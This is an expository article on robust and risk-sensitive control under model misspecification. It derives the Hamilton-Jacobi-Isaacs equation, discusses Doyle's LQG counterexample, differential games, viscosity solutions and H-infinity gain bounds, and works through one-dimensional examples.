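# Risk-sensitive and robust control under model misspecification: the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation

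## Control with a model that may be wrong

Control theory is the study of how to steer a system that changes over time, such as an aircraft or a chemical reactor. The designer writes equations for how the system moves, chooses a cost function that grows as the system strays from its desired state, and computes a rule that turns measurements into actions. The designer knows that these equations, called the *nominal model*, are only an approximation. *Model misspecification* is any difference between the nominal model and the system that generates the data.

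Robust control and risk-sensitive control are two methods for finding a control rule that still works when the real system differs from the model in ways nobody can list in advance. Robust control lets an imagined opponent disturb the model, while risk-sensitive control penalises the exponential of the cost. Both lead to the same partial differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs (HJI) equation, which extends the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation used when the model is trusted.

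### State, cost and the value function

The *state* $x$ is a list of numbers that, together with the future inputs, determines how the system evolves. For a pendulum, it consists of the angle and the angular velocity. The *control* $u$ is the input that the designer chooses, such as the torque of a motor, and the model has the form $\dot x = f(x,u)$. *Feedback* means that $u$ depends on the current state instead of following a timetable fixed at the start. The timetable would do just as well if the model were exact and there were no noise, so feedback has an advantage only when the state departs from the model's prediction.

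The *running cost* $\ell(x,u)$ is the cost per unit of time, and the designer wants to minimise its integral up to some final time $T$, plus perhaps a charge for the final state. The *value function* $V(x,t)$ is the best achievable remaining cost from state $x$ at time $t$. Richard Bellman's dynamic programming, from the 1950s, rests on the remark that after the first step of an optimal plan, the rest of the plan must be optimal from wherever that step ended. Over a short time $dt$ this gives

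$$V(x,t) = \min_u \{\, \ell(x,u)\,dt + V(x + f(x,u)\,dt,\; t+dt) \,\}.$$

Expand the last term to first order, writing $V_x$ for the gradient of $V$ in the state and $V_t$ for its derivative in time. The term $V(x,t)$ cancels from both sides, and division by $dt$ leaves the *Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman (HJB) equation*:

$$-V_t = \min_u \{\, \ell(x,u) + V_x^\top f(x,u) \,\}.$$

The designer now searches for a single vector $u$ at each state and time, instead of searching over whole functions of time. The bracket combines an action's immediate cost with how fast the action moves the system towards states with higher future cost. But the designer has to solve a partial differential equation backwards from the final time, with as many space dimensions as the state has components.

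The derivation assumes that $V$ is differentiable. In practice one often argues in the other direction, as Tedrake (2009) does in *Analytical Optimal Control with the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Sufficiency Theorem*. If a smooth function satisfies the equation and its end condition, then it is the value function and the minimising $u$ is optimal, so one can guess a function and check that it satisfies both.

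### The linear-quadratic problem

The one large class of problems where a guess works has linear dynamics and a quadratic cost. In the standard linear-quadratic problem,

$$\dot x = Ax + Bu + Dh, \qquad \ell = \tfrac12\,(x^\top Q x + u^\top R u),$$

where $h$ stands for whatever pushes on the system besides the control, and $D$ records where it pushes. The symmetric matrix $Q$ is nonnegative definite and $R$ is positive definite, so every control action costs something. Take $h = 0$ for now.

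The bracket in the HJB equation is then quadratic in $u$. Setting its derivative $Ru + B^\top V_x$ to zero gives $u = -R^{-1}B^\top V_x$, and substituting this back gives

$$-V_t = \tfrac12 x^\top Q x + V_x^\top A x - \tfrac12 V_x^\top B R^{-1} B^\top V_x.$$

Now guess $V = \tfrac12 x^\top P(t)\, x$ with $P$ symmetric, so that $V_x = Px$. The middle term $x^\top PAx$ is a number and equals its own transpose, so it is the same as $\tfrac12 x^\top(PA + A^\top P)x$. Every term now has the form one half of $x^\top(\cdot)\,x$, and the equation holds for all $x$ exactly when the matrices match:

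$$-\dot P = Q + A^\top P + PA - PBR^{-1}B^\top P.$$

This is the *Riccati equation*. The partial differential equation has reduced to ordinary differential equations for the entries of one matrix, and the optimal control is a linear feedback, $u = -Kx$ with $K = R^{-1}B^\top P$, which engineers call the linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR. Over a long horizon, $P$ settles to a constant and the left side becomes zero. For the infinite-horizon cost to be finite, *Linear-Quadratic Problems* requires $(A,B)$ to be stabilisable, meaning that the control can influence every unstable motion, and $(A,Q)$ to be detectable, meaning that every unstable motion affects the cost.

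A one-dimensional example, used again later, is the system $\dot x = x + u$ with running cost $\tfrac12(qx^2 + u^2)$. Without control, any nonzero state moves away from zero. The Riccati equation is $0 = q + 2p - p^2$, and its stabilising solution is $p = 1 + \sqrt{1+q}$. The control is $u = -px$, and the controlled system obeys $\dot x = -\sqrt{1+q}\;x$. As $q$ decreases to zero, the gain $p$ approaches 2.

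### Why noise in the model buys no caution

Real systems do not follow their equations exactly, and the obvious response is to add noise. Replacing $h$ by white noise gives $dx = (Ax+Bu)\,dt + D\,dw$, where $w$ is a Brownian motion. Over a time $dt$, the noise moves the state by an amount of order $\sqrt{dt}$. The square of this amount is of order $dt$, so the second-order term of the Taylor expansion remains, and the right side of the HJB equation gains the term $\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}(DD^\top V_{xx})$. Todorov (2014), in *Linear-Quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) Controllers*, makes the same linear-quadratic substitution in this noisy equation.

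With the guess $V = \tfrac12 x^\top P x + c(t)$, the second derivative $V_{xx}$ is $P$, so the extra term $\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}(DD^\top P)$ does not depend on $x$. It enters only the equation for $c$, which is $-\dot c = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}(DD^\top P)$, and leaves the Riccati equation for $P$ and the gain $K$ unchanged. In the one-dimensional case with noise of strength $s$, the long-run cost per unit of time is $\tfrac12 s^2 p$. Doubling the noise quadruples this cost but does not change the control law $u = -px$.

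Economists call this property *certainty equivalence* and credit it to Herbert Simon and Henri Theil, who described it in the 1950s. Hansen and Sargent (2004) point out in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”* that the decision maker would prefer less noise but does not act differently when there is more of it. They distinguish noise, where the distribution is known but the next draw is not, from doubt about the model, where the distribution itself is unknown, which they regard as worse.

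A designer who distrusts the model and therefore raises the noise covariance gets a larger predicted cost but the same controller. White noise averages to zero and does not depend on the state, whereas a typical model error varies with it. For example, an actuator that is ten per cent too strong pushes the same way every time the system returns to the same state. $D$ enters the Riccati equation and changes the gain only when $h$ may respond to the state, as it does when the imagined opponent chooses it.

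### Ways of being wrong

*Minimax LQG Control* (Petersen, 2006) takes examples of model error from electrical circuits. The simplest error is a wrong parameter, such as a resistance that differs from its nominal value or drifts over time. A subtler one is neglected dynamics. Neighbouring conductors in a circuit have a small parasitic capacitance, and a model that omits it has fewer state variables than the true system.

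A linear model usually ignores some of the system's nonlinearity. For example, lecture slides from the University of Washington replace $\sin\theta$ with $\theta$ to balance an inverted pendulum. The error is less than 0.2 per cent of the angle at a tenth of a radian but about 16 per cent at one radian, so the model is least accurate when the pendulum is falling over.

The noise may also differ from the distribution assumed in the model. *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (MacMillan and McCuller, 2026) designs a controller for the mirrors of LIGO, the observatory that first detected gravitational waves. Standard methods assume white noise, which is equally strong at all frequencies. At LIGO the noise ranges over 8 to 12 orders of magnitude between slow seismic motion and the interferometer's sensors, so the designer has to fit filters that reproduce the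 noise spectrum.

A wrong noise distribution is less dangerous than the other errors. It makes a linear controller perform worse than predicted, but external noise cannot by itself make a stable linear loop unstable. The other errors can make it unstable because they alter the loop.

### Doyle's counterexample

The *stability margin* is the classical measure of how much a feedback loop can change before it becomes unstable. The gain margin is the range of factors $m$ by which the strength of the control can be multiplied without making the system unstable. The phase margin is the extra lag, in degrees of a sinusoidal cycle, that the loop can tolerate.

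The LQR has good margins although its design never mentions them, and the value function explains why. Suppose the actuator delivers $m$ times what the controller commands, so that $\dot x = (A - mBK)x$. Differentiating $\tfrac12 x^\top P x$ along this motion and using the constant-$P$ Riccati equation gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\tfrac12 x^\top P x = -\tfrac12 x^\top Q x - (m - \tfrac12)\,x^\top PBR^{-1}B^\top P x.$$

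For every $m > 1/2$, the right side is never positive, so the nominal value function keeps falling and the state returns to zero. The bound is sharp because stability in the one-dimensional case requires $m > 1/p$, and $p$ can be arbitrarily close to 2.

In an *Editorial* on the history of the subject, Safonov and Fan (1997) credit the gain result to P. K. Wong's 1975 MIT master's thesis. Wong proved it for several control channels varying at once, and a year later Safonov and Michael Athans added a phase margin of 60 degrees in each channel. Flight-control engineers still use these guarantees. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026), on an unwanted rolling oscillation of aircraft, relies on them because they hold at every flight condition a design must cover.

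They assume, however, that the controller can measure the whole state. Usually it has only a noisy measurement $y = Cx + v$. The linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller applies the LQR gain to a state estimate from a Kalman filter, which runs a copy of the nominal model and corrects it with each measurement. This combination is optimal if the model is right.

By the mid-1970s, LQG controllers were showing problems. Safonov and Fan recall a classified study in which one made a Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. A study of the F-8C Crusader aircraft also gave disappointing results. It was still unclear whether the LQR's guaranteed margins survive the addition of the filter. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that they do not.

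His example has two states and one measurement:

$$\dot x_1 = x_1 + x_2 + w, \qquad \dot x_2 = x_2 + u + w, \qquad y = x_1 + v.$$

The process noise $w$ has intensity $\sigma$, the measurement noise $v$ has intensity 1, and the cost weighs $q(x_1+x_2)^2$ against $u^2$. The optimal feedback is $u = -f(\hat x_1 + \hat x_2)$ with $f = 2 + \sqrt{4+q}$, where hats mark the filter's estimates. The filter corrects both estimates with the gain $d = 2 + \sqrt{4+\sigma}$. Now let the true system respond to $mu$ instead of $u$, while the filter goes on assuming $m = 1$. The combined system has a characteristic polynomial of degree four, and stability requires its last two coefficients to be positive:

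$$d + f - 4 + 2(m-1)df > 0, \qquad 1 + (1-m)df > 0.$$

The second condition holds only if $m$ is below $1 + 1/(df)$. The first gives a lower bound on $m$, and both bounds approach 1 as $d$ and $f$ grow. If the controller could measure both states, the same feedback gain would stabilise the system for every $m > 2/f$.

| $q = \sigma$ | Both states measured | With the Kalman filter, at most |
|---|---|---|
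| near 0 | $m > 0.5$ | $0.875 < m < 1.0625$ |
| 60 | $m > 0.2$ | $0.92 < m < 1.01$ |
| 9,600 | $m > 0.02$ | $0.9902 < m < 1.0001$ |

In the last row, an actuator stronger than nominal by one part in ten thousand destabilizes the system. Even with the gentlest tuning, the system remains stable only up to an excess of about six per cent. Raising $\sigma$, which a designer might do for safety, shrinks the margin here. Doyle observed that control engineers had often treated heavier state weights and larger assumed noise as ways to make a design less sensitive.

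Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, call their own discrete-time variant of Doyle's example contrived, though they also find the same fragility in a system that is stable without any control. They note that in discrete time even the LQR with full measurements has no uniform margin. The LIGO controllers are better evidence that this fragility occurs outside constructed examples, because the interferometer was not designed as a counterexample. All the pure LQG designs that MacMillan and McCuller computed for one mirror-alignment loop had phase margins below 10 degrees, where 30 is the usual minimum, and the interferometer's operating conditions drift. An LQG controller can still be robust, but Doyle's result means that optimality under the nominal model guarantees nothing about nearby models, so the designer must check each case or include the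 model error in the problem from the start. According to *An approach to the LQG/LTR design problem with specifications* (2025), the counterexample led to considerable research in the 1980s on restoring the lost margins.

More data does not always remove the excess cost caused by a wrong model. Lee and colleagues consider a learner that estimates one entry of the input matrix $B$ but fixes the other at $1+\varepsilon$ when its true value is 1. The estimate converges to the correct value, but an excess cost proportional to $\varepsilon^2$ remains. The coefficient of $\varepsilon^2$ grows without bound as the control weight and the sensor noise, which are equal in their example, go to zero.

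## Treating model error as an opponent: the differential game and the Isaacs equation

White noise leaves the control law unchanged because, unlike an opponent, it cannot respond to the state. Military research had already produced a theory of two players steering one system. A *differential game* is a game in which the players continuously choose inputs to a differential equation. The mathematician Rufus Isaacs developed the theory at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, to study problems such as a missile chasing an aircraft. Breitner, in *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games*, dates the first paper to November 1951 and notes that Isaacs published the theory only inside RAND until 1965, the year his book *Differential games* made it public. Bernhard (2015), in *Pursuit-Evasion Games and Zero-sum Two-person Differential Games*, credits Isaacs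 with independently inventing, under other names, the ideas of state, control and feedback, and the optimality principle that control theorists attribute to Bellman.

### The game

In a pursuit problem both players exist. In robust control only the designer does, and the opponent is a way of computing what the worst model error would do. The system is

$$\dot x = f(x,u) + \sigma(x,u)\,h.$$

Here $f$ is the nominal model, $h$ is the disturbance the opponent chooses, and the matrix $\sigma$ determines which components of the state the disturbance can move. In the standard linear-quadratic problem, $f = Ax + Bu$ and $\sigma = D$.

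A model error corresponds to some $h$ whenever $h$, acting through $\sigma$, can reproduce its effect. For example, if an actuator is ten per cent too strong, the true system responds to $1.1u$, and when $D = B$ this is the disturbance $h = 0.1u$. The game cannot represent an error in a part of the dynamics that $\sigma$ does not reach, so the designer has to decide where the model might be wrong when choosing $\sigma$.

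The two players compete over a single number,

$$J = \int_0^T \left\{ \ell(x,u) - \tfrac{\gamma^2}{2}|h|^2 \right\} dt + g(x(T)),$$

where $g$ is the charge for the final state. The designer wants $J$ small and the opponent wants it large, which makes the game *zero-sum*. If disturbance were free, the opponent could usually push without limit and make the cost infinite. The *soft penalty* $\tfrac{\gamma^2}{2}|h|^2$ makes large disturbances expensive, and a smaller $\gamma$ makes them cheaper. (A hard bound on $h$ is the alternative, and it leads to a different equation.)

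Fleming (2006), in *Risk Sensitive Stochastic Control and Differential Games*, motivates the penalty by comparison with the traditional min-max approach, which he considers ultraconservative because it guards against every possible disturbance as if all were equally likely. Subtracting a penalty is like rating how plausible each disturbance is, with the nominal model, $h = 0$, rated most plausible.

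### Deriving the equation

The derivation repeats the dynamic programming argument for the HJB equation, with one more player. Over a short time $dt$,

$$V(x,t) = \min_u \max_h \left\{ \left[\ell(x,u) - \tfrac{\gamma^2}{2}|h|^2\right]dt + V\big(x + [f(x,u) + \sigma(x,u)h]\,dt,\; t+dt\big) \right\}.$$

Expand $V$ to first order, cancel $V(x,t)$ and divide by $dt$. The result is the *Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs (HJI) equation*:

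$$-V_t = \min_u \max_h \left\{ \ell(x,u) + V_x^\top\big[f(x,u) + \sigma(x,u)h\big] - \tfrac{\gamma^2}{2}|h|^2 \right\}, \qquad V(x,T) = g(x).$$

Only two terms contain $h$, and completing the square in them gives

$$V_x^\top\sigma h - \tfrac{\gamma^2}{2}|h|^2 = \tfrac{1}{2\gamma^2}\,|\sigma^\top V_x|^2 - \tfrac{\gamma^2}{2}\left|h - \tfrac{1}{\gamma^2}\sigma^\top V_x\right|^2.$$

The last term is never positive, so the opponent does best by making it zero. Writing $\theta = 1/\gamma^2$, the worst disturbance is

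$$h^* = \theta\,\sigma^\top V_x,$$

and the HJI equation becomes

$$-V_t = \min_u \left\{ \ell(x,u) + V_x^\top f(x,u) + \tfrac{\theta}{2}\,|\sigma(x,u)^\top V_x|^2 \right\}.$$

This is the HJB equation with one extra term. At $\theta = 0$ the penalty on the disturbance is infinite, and the equation reduces to the HJB equation for the trusted model.

The gradient $V_x$ points in the direction in which the remaining cost rises fastest, and a disturbance $h$ raises that cost at the rate $V_x^\top\sigma h$. For a given size of $h$, this rate is greatest when $h$ points along $\sigma^\top V_x$, which is the direction of $h^*$. The disturbance can push the state only in directions that $\sigma$ allows. An unknown torque on a pendulum, for example, acts directly only on the angular velocity, so the slope of $V$ in the angle does not affect $h^*$.

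The opponent increases the size of its push, $|h|$, until the marginal damage, $|\sigma^\top V_x|$, equals the marginal penalty, $\gamma^2|h|$. Near the target, $V$ is almost flat, so a push does little harm and the opponent hardly uses it. Where the slope is twice as great, the opponent pushes twice as hard and the extra term is four times as large. At the optimum, the damage is $\theta|\sigma^\top V_x|^2$, and the penalty offsets half of it.

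The opponent always pushes the state in the direction that increases $V$, whereas white noise does so only half the time. With $V = \tfrac12 x^\top Px$, the opponent's term is $\tfrac{\theta}{2}x^\top PDD^\top Px$, which is quadratic in $x$ and therefore enters the Riccati equation. If $\sigma$ depends on $u$, this term also gives the designer a reason to avoid actions that expose the system to disturbance.

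Take the earlier one-dimensional system with a disturbance added, $\dot x = x + u + h$, with running cost $\tfrac12(8x^2 + u^2)$ and an infinite horizon. Without an opponent, $0 = 8 + 2p - p^2$, so $p = 4$ and the standard regulator is $u = -4x$. With $\theta = 5/8$, the HJI equation and the guess $V = \tfrac12 px^2$ give

$$0 = 8 + 2p - \left(1 - \tfrac58\right)p^2,$$

with the positive solution $p = 8$. The designer now uses $u = -8x$ and the worst disturbance is $h^* = \theta p x = 5x$. Together they give $\dot x = -2x$, so the state still returns to zero. The standard regulator facing the same disturbance gives $\dot x = 2x$, and the state runs away.

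### Who moves first

The HJI equation above has $\min_u$ outside and $\max_h$ inside, so at every instant the opponent chooses $h$ already knowing $u$. Exchanging the two operations gives the designer this advantage instead. In general

$$\max_h \min_u \{\cdots\} \;\le\; \min_u \max_h \{\cdots\},$$

because a player who sees the other's choice can do no worse than one who does not. The equation with $\min\max$ belongs to the *upper value* $V^+$ of the game, and the equation with $\max\min$ to the *lower value* $V^-$.

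A small static example shows that the min-max and the max-min can differ. Let the payoff be $uh - \tfrac12 h^2$, where $h$ is any real number but the control $u$ can only be $-1$ or $1$. If the designer commits first, the opponent answers with $h = u$ and gets $\tfrac12$. If the opponent commits first, the designer chooses $u$ so that $uh = -|h|$. Any nonzero $h$ then makes the payoff negative, so the opponent chooses $h = 0$ and gets 0. The min-max is therefore $\tfrac12$ and the max-min is 0.

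The difference accumulates when the players repeat this at every instant. Let $\dot x = uh$, with terminal cost $g(x) = x$ and no running cost apart from a penalty $\tfrac12h^2$. The upper value is $x + \tfrac12(T-t)$ and the lower value is $x$.

A definition of the game must specify what each player may know and do over time. The obvious choice is feedback, with $u = \varphi(x,t)$ for the designer and a similar rule for the opponent. Bernhard explains that this is awkward because many games have discontinuous optimal feedback rules, and a differential equation with a discontinuous right side may have no solution, or several. Isaacs had devoted a 1954 memorandum, *Differential Games II*, to the question of what a differential game is, and mathematicians kept proposing answers for the next three decades.

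The standard answer today is the *Elliott-Kalton strategy*, named after Robert Elliott and Nigel Kalton. It is a rule that turns the other player's whole input function into one's own, subject to one restriction: if two input functions of the other player agree up to some time, the responses must agree up to that time too. The rule may therefore use the other player's past and present, but not the future. With $\beta$ a strategy of the opponent and $\alpha$ a strategy of the designer, the two values are

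$$V^+ = \sup_\beta\, \inf_{u(\cdot)} J(u, \beta[u]), \qquad V^- = \inf_\alpha\, \sup_{h(\cdot)} J(\alpha[h], h).$$

In the example, the opponent secures the upper value with $\beta[u] = u$, and the designer secures the lower value with a strategy that always gives $u$ the opposite sign to $h$.

The upper value is defined here with the supremum on the outside, but its differential equation has the minimum on the outside. *Differential Hybrid Games* (2015) explains that the order changes because the players choose objects of different types. In the definition, the opponent chooses in advance a complete rule for responding to the designer's current action. In the differential equation, the opponent chooses a single vector, so it must choose after the designer to have the same information.

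Other definitions lead to the same equations. In *Stochastic Perron's method and elementary strategies for zero-sum differential games* (2013), both players use feedback from a restricted class, and the upper value again satisfies the upper equation. *Value Function of Differential Games without Isaacs Conditions* (2012) lets the players randomise over short time intervals, and the gap between the upper and lower values closes as the intervals shrink. In the example above, suppose the designer tosses a fair coin for each setting of the switch, and the opponent has to choose $h$ without seeing the toss. The expected push is then zero, and both values are $x$.

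The two values also agree without randomisation if

$$\min_u \max_h \{\cdots\} = \max_h \min_u \{\cdots\}$$

for every state, time and gradient. This is *Isaacs' condition*. Maldonado López and Oliu-Barton (2013), in *A strategy-based proof of the existence of the value*, treat the bracket as the payoff of a one-shot local game, which the players face at each moment with the gradient held fixed. The condition requires each of these local games to have a value of its own. The upper and lower HJI equations are then identical, and if their solution is unique the whole game has a single value.

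Fleming points out that the condition holds whenever $\sigma$ does not depend on $u$. The bracket then splits into a part containing only $u$ and a part containing only $h$,

$$\left\{\ell(x,u) + V_x^\top f(x,u)\right\} + \left\{V_x^\top\sigma(x) h - \tfrac{\gamma^2}{2}|h|^2\right\},$$

and each player can optimise one part without knowing the other's choice. This covers the standard linear-quadratic problem, where $\sigma$ is the constant matrix $D$. The condition can hold in other cases too. Qiu and Yong (2011), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Equations and Two-Person Zero-Sum Differential Games with Unbounded Controls*, allow the running cost to contain products of $u$ and $h$. If the bracket is quadratic, curving upwards in $u$ and downwards in $h$, it still has a unique saddle point, meaning a pair of choices from which neither player gains by deviating alone.

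Where the upper and lower values differ, the upper value is safer for a designer who distrusts the model. A model error can depend on the current control action, as the error of a miscalibrated actuator does, so it is risky to assume that the designer can see $h$ before choosing $u$. Fleming also obtains the upper value from the exponential cost as the noise becomes small.

### When the value function has no gradient

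The derivation assumed that $V$ has a gradient everywhere, which is often false. In a standard example with no opponent, a point on the interval from $-1$ to $1$ moves with $\dot x = u$ and $|u| \le 1$, and the aim is to leave the interval as soon as possible. The best plan is to go to the nearer end at full speed, so $V(x) = 1 - |x|$. At $x = 0$ the two directions are equally good, and $V$ has a corner there instead of a gradient.

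The running cost is 1 and the HJB equation reduces to $0 = 1 - |V_x|$, with $V = 0$ at both ends. If the equation has to hold only where $V$ is differentiable, it has many solutions. Any zigzag with slopes $1$ and $-1$ that starts and ends at zero satisfies it, including $|x| - 1$, which gives negative exit times. A useful definition of a solution has to admit the true value function and exclude the other zigzags.

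In the early 1980s Michael Crandall and Pierre-Louis Lions found such a definition, the *viscosity solution*, which tests $V$ at corners by means of smooth functions that touch it. Write the equation as $V_t + H(x,V_x) = 0$, where $H$ is the min-max of the bracket. A continuous function $V$ that satisfies the end condition is a viscosity solution if every smooth function $\varphi$ passes two tests:

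- where $\varphi$ touches $V$ from above, $\varphi_t + H(x,\varphi_x) \ge 0$;
- where $\varphi$ touches $V$ from below, $\varphi_t + H(x,\varphi_x) \le 0$.

At a point where $V$ is differentiable, $\varphi$ has the same derivatives as $V$, and the two inequalities together give back the original equation. In the exit problem $H = 1 - |V_x|$. A smooth function touching the peak of $1-|x|$ from above has a slope between $-1$ and $1$, so $1 - |\varphi_x| \ge 0$. No smooth function can touch the peak from below, so the other inequality holds trivially there. Every other zigzag has a valley inside the interval. A horizontal line touches the valley from below, which would require $1 - 0 \le 0$, so the true value function $1-|x|$ is the only zigzag that satisfies both inequalities.

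The name "viscosity solution" comes from fluid mechanics, where viscosity adds a second-derivative term to the equations of a fluid. Adding a small term of this kind to the Isaacs equation smooths the corners of its solution, and as the term shrinks to zero, the smoothed solution converges to the viscosity solution.

Lawrence Evans and Panagiotis Souganidis used this definition in 1984 to connect Isaacs's equation rigorously to the game. Games are harder to solve than ordinary control problems. In a control problem, Bernhard notes, the vector that serves as the gradient is continuous along an optimal path, so one can compute the path by itself from ordinary differential equations. In a game the gradient may jump along the path, and one can find the jumps only by constructing the whole family of optimal paths. Bernhard therefore saw no practical method for games with more than three or four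 state dimensions, except for the linear-quadratic game.

### Uniqueness for quadratic value functions

If a viscosity solution is unique, any function that passes the tests must be the value of the game. But the standard theorems establish uniqueness among *bounded* functions. Fleming assumes a compact control set and bounded costs with bounded derivatives, and obtains a unique solution among bounded functions with bounded slope. *Stochastic Differential Games and Viscosity Solutions of Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman-Isaacs Equations* treats games with white noise in a class that includes functions of linear growth.

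The function $\tfrac12x^\top Px$ satisfies neither restriction, since its values and its slope both grow without limit. If the slope of $V$ is bounded, then under Fleming's assumptions the worst disturbance $h^* = \theta\sigma^\top V_x$ is bounded too, and forbidding disturbances above some large size changes nothing. For a quadratic $V$, however, the worst disturbance grows in proportion to the state, so no fixed limit is large enough. The extra term in the HJI equation is also quadratic in the gradient, whereas the usual uniqueness proofs need at most linear growth.

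Da Lio and Ley (2006), in *Uniqueness Results for Second Order Bellman-Isaacs Equations under Quadratic Growth Assumptions*, prove uniqueness among continuous functions that grow no faster than a constant times $1 + |x|^2$. Their main theorem has these conditions:

- only one of the two players may have an unbounded set of choices;
- the dynamics grow at most linearly, and the costs at most quadratically, in the state and in the unbounded input;
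- the player with unbounded choices pays at least a fixed positive multiple of the square of the input, up to a term that grows no faster than $|x|^2$;
- any white noise has a strength that grows at most linearly in the state and does not grow with the inputs.

The functions involved must also be continuous, with some regularity in the state. A robust control problem fits these assumptions if the actuators have limits and only the disturbance is unbounded. Da Lio and Ley give such a problem as an application, with the penalty $\tfrac{\gamma^2}{2}|h|^2$.

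In the standard linear-quadratic problem both $u$ and $h$ are unbounded. The gradient then appears in the HJI equation through

$$-\tfrac12 V_x^\top\left(BR^{-1}B^\top - \theta DD^\top\right)V_x,$$

where the designer and the opponent contribute with opposite signs. Da Lio and Ley can treat this case if one contribution dominates in every direction, so that the matrix in brackets is positive definite or negative definite. That is restrictive. With fewer actuators than states there are directions in which $BR^{-1}B^\top$ is zero, so the designer's part cannot dominate everywhere.

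Qiu and Yong close this gap for finite horizons. They need neither bounded inputs nor a dominant player because they compare only functions whose slope grows at most linearly with the state, a class that includes every quadratic function. The linear-quadratic game satisfies the conditions of their uniqueness theorem, so if the Riccati equation has a solution up to the final time, the quadratic function built from it is the only viscosity solution in this class.

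Uniqueness does not guarantee that a solution exists. Da Lio and Ley give a one-player example, $\dot x = u$, with running cost $\rho(u^2 + x^2)$ and a final reward $x^2$. For $\rho < 1$ the value is finite only if the horizon is shorter than $\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$, which is about 0.55 for $\rho = \tfrac12$. With more time, the player can make the final reward exceed the running cost by any amount by moving far enough out. In the game, lightly penalized disturbances can make the value infinite in a similar way.

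On an infinite horizon even uniqueness fails. Qiu and Yong solve a stationary equation that has two quadratic solutions, both smooth. The one-dimensional example above also has two, because $0 = 8 + 2p - \tfrac38p^2$ has the second root $p = -8/3$. The running cost is never negative, and an opponent who does nothing incurs no penalty, so the value of the game cannot be negative, which rules out this root. The negative root would also lead to $u = \tfrac83x$, which pushes the state away from zero. The designer must therefore check which solution is the value of the game.

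### A cost bound for every disturbance

For a smooth solution, much of this theory is unnecessary. Suppose that $W(x,t)$ is smooth and satisfies the HJI equation with $W(x,T) = g(x)$, and let $u^*(x,t)$ be the minimising control. Run the system with $u = u^*$ and an arbitrary disturbance $h$. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}W(x(t),t) = W_t + W_x^\top\left[f(x,u^*) + \sigma h\right].$$

Now use the HJI equation to replace $W_t$, and the completed square to replace $W_x^\top\sigma h$. With $h^* = \theta\sigma^\top W_x$, everything collapses to

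$$\frac{d}{dt}W(x(t),t) = -\ell(x,u^*) + \tfrac{\gamma^2}{2}|h|^2 - \tfrac{\gamma^2}{2}|h - h^*|^2.$$

Integrating from 0 to $T$ and rearranging,

$$\int_0^T \ell\,dt + g(x(T)) = W(x(0),0) + \tfrac{\gamma^2}{2}\int_0^T|h|^2dt - \tfrac{\gamma^2}{2}\int_0^T|h-h^*|^2dt.$$

The last term can only lower the cost, so the actual cost is at most $W(x(0),0)$ plus $\tfrac{\gamma^2}{2}$ times the integral of $|h|^2$. This *verification argument* requires only that the differential equation has a solution up to time $T$ and that the integral of $|h|^2$ is finite. The disturbance $h$ may depend on the state, the control or the past, and it need not be the worst one or come from an adversary.

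Once the designer's rule is fixed, it also makes no difference whether the opponent reacts to the state or chooses all its inputs in advance. Any reaction produces some function $h(t)$, and applying that function from the start would cause the same motion. Bernhard attributes this observation to Leonard Berkovitz and uses it to define a saddle point by testing each player's feedback rule only against the other player's fixed input functions.

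By the same calculation, the HJI equation implies that if the opponent always responds with $h = \theta\sigma(x,u)^\top W_x$, the cost minus the penalty is at least $W(x(0),0)$ for any control. No controller can guarantee a smaller value, so $W$ is the upper value of the game.

In the one-dimensional example, $W = 4x^2$ and $\tfrac{\gamma^2}{2} = 0.8$. Suppose that the true system is $\dot x = (1+k)x + u$, so that the model has the wrong coefficient and the disturbance is $h = kx$. Starting from $x(0) = 1$, the costs are:

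| Model error $k$ | Cost with $u = -8x$ | Guaranteed bound | Cost with the standard regulator, $u = -4x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.57 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 3.60 | 4.32 | 6.00 |
| 5 | 9.00 | 9.00 | infinite |
| 6 | 18.00 | 18.40 | infinite |

The bound is exact at $k = 5$, the worst disturbance, and loose elsewhere. When the model is correct, the robust controller's cost is about 29 per cent higher than the standard controller's. The bound grows with $k$ because the disturbance is proportional to the state and a larger error keeps the state away from zero for longer.

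The cost bound holds even if $W$ does not solve the HJI equation exactly. It is enough that $-W_t$ is at least the maximum of the bracket over $h$ for the chosen control, and that $W(x,T) \ge g(x)$, because the equality above then becomes an inequality in the right direction. A designer who cannot solve the equation can therefore look for a smooth function that satisfies these two conditions, though the resulting bound is looser.

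## Which model errors a bounded disturbance gain covers (H-infinity control)

The cost bound holds for every disturbance $h$, but it contains the integral of $|h|^2$. When $h$ represents a model error, the designer does not know this integral in advance, because an error such as $h = kx$ grows with the state $x$. If the error makes the loop unstable, the integral is infinite and the bound is useless. To rule this out, the designer needs a limit on how strongly a disturbance affects the system and another on how strongly the system drives the error.

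### The gain from disturbance to output

Collect everything the cost penalises into one output vector $z$, scaled so that $\ell = \tfrac12|z|^2$. In the standard linear-quadratic problem, $z$ consists of $Q^{1/2}x$ and $R^{1/2}u$. The *energy* of a signal is the integral of its squared length. The system has gain at most $\gamma$ if, starting from rest,

$$\int_0^T |z|^2\,dt \;\le\; \gamma^2\int_0^T|h|^2\,dt$$

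for every $T$ and every disturbance of finite energy.

For a stable linear system, one can find the gain frequency by frequency. A sinusoidal disturbance eventually produces a sinusoidal output of the same frequency $\omega$, and the frequency response matrix $G(j\omega)$ gives the output's size and phase. Write $\|G(j\omega)\|$ for the largest factor by which this matrix can scale a vector's length (its largest singular value). The *H-infinity norm* of $G$ is the peak of this factor over all frequencies. Kwakernaak (1993) explains in *Robust Control and H∞-Optimization* that this peak equals the gain by Parseval's theorem, which expresses a signal's energy as a sum over its frequencies. The norm is named after a space of functions that the mathematician Hardy introduced.

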